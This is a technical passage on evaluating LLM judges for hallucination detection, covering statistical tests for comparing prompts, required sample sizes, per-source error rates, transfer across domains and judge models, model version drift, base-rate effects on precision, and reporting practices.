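In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used the exact test on groundedness judges. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and a fixed rule combined their votes. A GEPA-style optimiser rewrote their prompts. Two of the new versions each got 16 of 24 verdicts right on the development set. On 120 held-out texts, one got 71 right and the other 61, compared with 64 for the original prompts.

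The better version corrected seven of the original's errors and introduced none. If the two versions were equally accurate, a result this one-sided would have a probability of 2 × (½)⁷ = 0.016. But Ji had compared seven alternatives on those 120 texts, and multiplying by seven to allow for this (the Bonferroni correction) gives 0.11, so luck remains a plausible explanation. A replication found a gain of 5.0 points (p = 0.031), which makes a real improvement more likely. All seven corrections were on texts where the original panel had abstained, which Ji counted as errors. The new prompts made the panel abstain less often, but there is little sign that they helped it check evidence.

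A larger net gain can be weaker evidence of improvement when optimisation also breaks many answers. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's comparisons, on 393 multiple-choice questions, optimisation fixed 31 answers and broke 23. The net gain of eight is one more than Ji's, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time if the two prompts were equally accurate.

### How many texts the comparison needs

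Suppose the prompts disagree on a share *d* of texts and the new one is more accurate by *g*. For each text, the difference between the prompts is 1, 0 or −1, with an average of *g* and a variance of *d* − *g*². To detect the gain 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

If the two prompts disagree on 10% of texts and the new one gains three points, the test needs 7.84 × 0.0991 / 0.0009, or about 860 texts. The new prompt would correct the old prompt's verdict on about 56 of them and introduce an error on about 30.

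| Disagreement between prompts | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 430 | 150 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 860 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 620 |

Testing each prompt on a different sample would take about 2,600 texts per prompt to detect a rise from 80% to 83%. The developer can estimate *d* before paying for labels, because counting disagreements only requires running both prompts on unlabelled texts.

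The formula assumes that the texts are independent. If each document supplies six responses and the differences within a document have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of texts rises by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, to about 1,300. The analysis should then resample whole documents instead of using McNemar's test on single texts.

A new prompt can improve an LLM judge and still leave it worse than a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to check this with at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 texts. The test estimates the probability that the judge's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator's, for example because it is closer to the majority view. On nine of the paper's ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting, though the quality of the judges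 varied with the prompt.

### Results by source, type and paraphrase

An average can hide serious failures. On HaluBench, MIPROv2 raised the overall score but lowered it on two of the six sources. Ji reports a more extreme case, in which a single GPT-5 mini judge flagged nearly every text in a set where each text joined four claims, including 99.8% of the fully supported ones. The two error rates would show a developer that the threshold was far too strict, whereas the judge's accuracy of 48.5% looks like guessing.

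The developer should therefore report recall and the false alarm rate for each source, and recall for each type of hallucination, such as contradictions, unsupported additions and wrong numbers. The developer should also include confidence intervals for small groups. For example, if the judge catches 17 of 20 wrong numbers, its recall is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 95%.

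The paraphrase test also needs repeating on the winning prompt, since a low ΔJSS loss for an earlier prompt doesn't guarantee a low loss for this one. The test doesn't require labels, so the developer can run it on live texts without using the test set. Scoring a few paraphrases on spare labelled texts is also useful. If the winner scores five points above all of them, its lead may depend on luck or a quirk of one model version.

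### Moving to a new domain

A prompt and threshold that suit one kind of text can fail on another because hallucination rates differ. *HalluScan* chose thresholds that maximised F1 in one domain and applied them to others. Hallucinations occurred in 93% of answers about science but only 2.5% of answers about common sense. Thresholds from high-rate domains gave an F1 of 0.06 on common sense, hardly better than the 0.05 a detector would get by flagging every answer.

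This result concerns thresholds more than wording, and the common-sense sample had only five hallucinated answers. Still, it suggests that the developer can start by labeling a sample from the new domain and adjusting the threshold, then search for a new prompt if the judge also separates hallucinated from faithful texts less well than before.

### Moving to another judge model

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of factuality benchmarks, provides direct evidence on groundedness judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compared an old judge prompt with a slightly modified one on 320 responses with human ratings. Its published scores treat "grounded" as the positive class. Converted to counts, they show 68 ungrounded responses and 252 grounded ones, with these results:

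| Judge | Old prompt: ungrounded caught | Old prompt: grounded flagged | New prompt: ungrounded caught | New prompt: grounded flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 18 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 19 | 31 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 24 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 3 | 12 | 17 |

The same small change made GPT-5 much stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. For GPT-5, most of the effect was a lower threshold, since d′ rose only from about 0.9 to 1.1. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.4. The benchmark's developers compared 13 combinations on these same responses and chose the new prompt with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, so the winners' scores are probably a little too high.

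Prompts also transfer unevenly between models on tasks other than judging. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts for solving chess puzzles from one model to another. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

A related problem arises when a developer uses a judge's feedback to improve the prompt of the model that writes the answers. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested this on Swiss law exams. They optimised the answering prompt with ProTeGi and left the judge prompt unchanged. Sixty questions supplied feedback, 240 served to select prompts, and 2,541 formed the test set. The judges were Qwen3-32B, which is lenient, and DeepSeek-V3, which is stricter. These are the gains over the benchmark's original prompt,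 in points out of 100:

| Answering model | Feedback from Qwen, scored by DeepSeek | Feedback and score from DeepSeek | Feedback from DeepSeek, scored by Qwen | Feedback and score from Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 | 5.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 | 4.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 | 6.51 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 | 6.74 |

For three of the four models, prompts optimised with feedback from the lenient judge, Qwen, scored higher with the strict judge, DeepSeek, than prompts optimised with DeepSeek's own feedback. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. DeepSeek's feedback led to narrow rules, such as which articles of the criminal code to avoid in a defamation case, while Qwen's led to general advice on structuring a legal analysis. They recommend optimising with a lenient judge.

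That advice rests on two judges and one random seed, and it may not suit hallucination detection, where a lenient judge could reward invented details. The scores also come from the judges themselves. The researchers read only ten of the improved answers, chosen because their scores had risen most, and all ten were longer than the originals. A developer who tunes a summariser against a hallucination judge should therefore check the result with a different judge and with human readers.

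### After the provider updates the model

At MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, a vendor's upgrade of a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers had not become worse and that confirming this took real investigation.

Newer versions of a judge model aren't consistently stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that graded essays. Agreement with human graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used the same prompt to score research proposals with old and new model versions. Qwen became more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment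 of each one. A paraphrase of the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores but made no difference to the previous version.

Zhang and Yang propose testing each new version on a fixed set of examples of known quality before using it. This takes about 200 calls and involves three checks:

1. If more than half the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good examples from bad ones, don't deploy the new version.
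2. If the order of the examples changes by more than it does between repeated runs of one version, rescore everything with the new version or keep the old one.
3. If the order holds but more than 10% of examples cross the pass mark, adjust the scale or the pass mark.

The cut-offs are conventions, and Zhang and Yang finalized them after seeing some of their data. For the GPT update, the checks indicated that an adjustment was needed. The adjustment reduced the share of proposals that passed under one version but failed under the other from 33% to 19%, so many verdicts can still differ after an adjustment. A yes-or-no hallucination judge has no scale to adjust, so its developer would have to compare recall and false alarms on the fixed set instead.

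Pinning a dated model version delays the problem, but providers retire old versions. During the essay study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers noticed within hours because they regularly sent the same few test items, called canaries, at temperature zero.

### When hallucinations are rare

Even a judge that passes all these tests can produce mostly false alarms in use. If a share π of texts contain hallucinations, the precision of its flags is

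π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

For a judge with a recall of 85% and a false alarm rate of 10%, 10,000 texts give these results:

| Share of texts with hallucinations | Hallucinated texts flagged | Faithful texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 500 | 89% |
| 20% | 1,700 | 800 | 68% |
| 2% | 170 | 980 | 15% |

At a 2% hallucination rate, reviewers would reject 85 of every 100 flags. For half the flags to be correct without losing recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.7%.

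The raw share of flagged texts is also a poor estimate of how often a system hallucinates. Here the judge flags 11.5% of texts, nearly six times the true rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, discusses a standard correction:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.115 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.02, the right answer, but when hallucinations are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If the actual false alarm rate were 11% instead of 10%, the same share of flags would imply a hallucination rate of 0.7%, and at 9% it would imply 3.3%. Errors of this size are common, since even a sample of 860 faithful texts gives a standard error of one percentage point on the false alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both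 error rates from human-labeled texts and reporting a confidence interval.

A judge can make different errors on each model's answers, which adds another risk when comparing two models. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the difference between its recall and false alarm rate was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. Fiedler found that using one set of error rates to correct both models' scores could reverse their apparent order. A developer who ranks models should label some answers from each.

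### The MagicSchool deployment

Rohlfs and colleagues had to deal with rare failures at a large scale. In six months, MagicSchool's judges made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second model did not confirm. The study covers 21 judges, each of which checks for a different fault, from unsafe advice to excessive praise. Only two check for false facts and ungrounded claims, so the study is evidence about running judges in general, not a hallucination benchmark.

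The team made three kinds of change:

- It softened the rubrics so that a judge would fail only clear violations, and in some cases only faults that dominated the response.
- It ran 16 of the judges several times on each text, up to five, and raised an alert only if every run failed it. A single pass ended the check, which kept the cost low.
- It chose the judge model separately for each fault.

On 2,482 synthetic test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which raised precision from 0.6% to 48.9%. The judge for ungrounded claims went from flagging 4.15% of the cases to flagging none. All 21 judges also caught every example in a separate set of 570 severe failures.

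The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The team tuned and tested the judges on the same 2,482 cases, with no held-out test set. It checked the original flags using fixed rules and human review, but checked the later ones entirely by hand. The team also made several changes at once, so their separate effects are unclear, although the rubrics appear to be the main cause based on its logs. In an early test with unchanged rubrics, requiring three failures instead of one reduced flags by only about 40% for three judges.

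The severe failures were deliberately obvious, so perfect recall on them is weak evidence that a judge can catch subtle hallucinations. One of the softer rules would be dangerous for a hallucination judge, because a single invented drug dose can matter even if it doesn't dominate a long and otherwise accurate answer. MagicSchool didn't apply that rule to its judges for factual accuracy and ungrounded claims.

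### When to search again

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, show why an optimised prompt needs monitoring. They simulated a stream of 500 chatbot messages, which GPT-5.4-nano rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and abruptly changed the mix of good and bad messages partway through. In one set of runs, rewriting the rubric had made the judge's error 58% lower than with the original prompt before the change. Just after the change, the error was 12% higher than with the original prompt. Further rewrites made it 25% lower by the end.

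Starting a new search when recent errors exceeded a limit worked better than searching on a fixed schedule. With a window of 20 messages, the average error was 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.53 for the schedule. But the simulation supplied an immediate human rating for every message, which no real system has.

In practice, a developer should consider a new search when:

- the provider changes the judge model and adjusting the threshold doesn't restore the old error rates;
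- the system starts handling new subjects, languages or document types;
- the definition of hallucination changes, in which case the old labels need revising first;
- reviewers reject more flags than the tests predicted, or find more hallucinations in a random sample of texts that the judge passed.

The random sample matters because reviewing only flagged texts never reveals a missed hallucination. If the flag rate rises, either the answering model or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell which one did. A simple check is to rerun the judge on stored answers. If its verdicts change more than they normally vary between repeated runs, the judge has changed. Each new prompt search also needs fresh test texts, because once a developer edits a prompt in response to test results, the test set has become a development set.

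### What to disclose

A report on a hallucination judge should include enough for another developer to repeat the test and apply the results elsewhere:

- the full prompt, including definitions, examples and answer format, and the rule for handling unreadable answers;
- the exact model version, its temperature or reasoning setting, and the date of the test;
- the number of prompts tried, including those written by hand, and how the developer chose among them;
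- the data splits, with the number of texts and source documents in each, the origin of the labels and the share of texts with hallucinations;
- the counts of correct and incorrect verdicts for each source and type, and the number of texts that the new prompt fixed and broke.

Readers can use the counts to calculate precision for their own rate of hallucinations. Companies are most likely to withhold the full prompt. MagicSchool treats its rubrics as a trade secret and published only excerpts, so outsiders can't test how a paraphrase or a new model would change its judges' verdicts.
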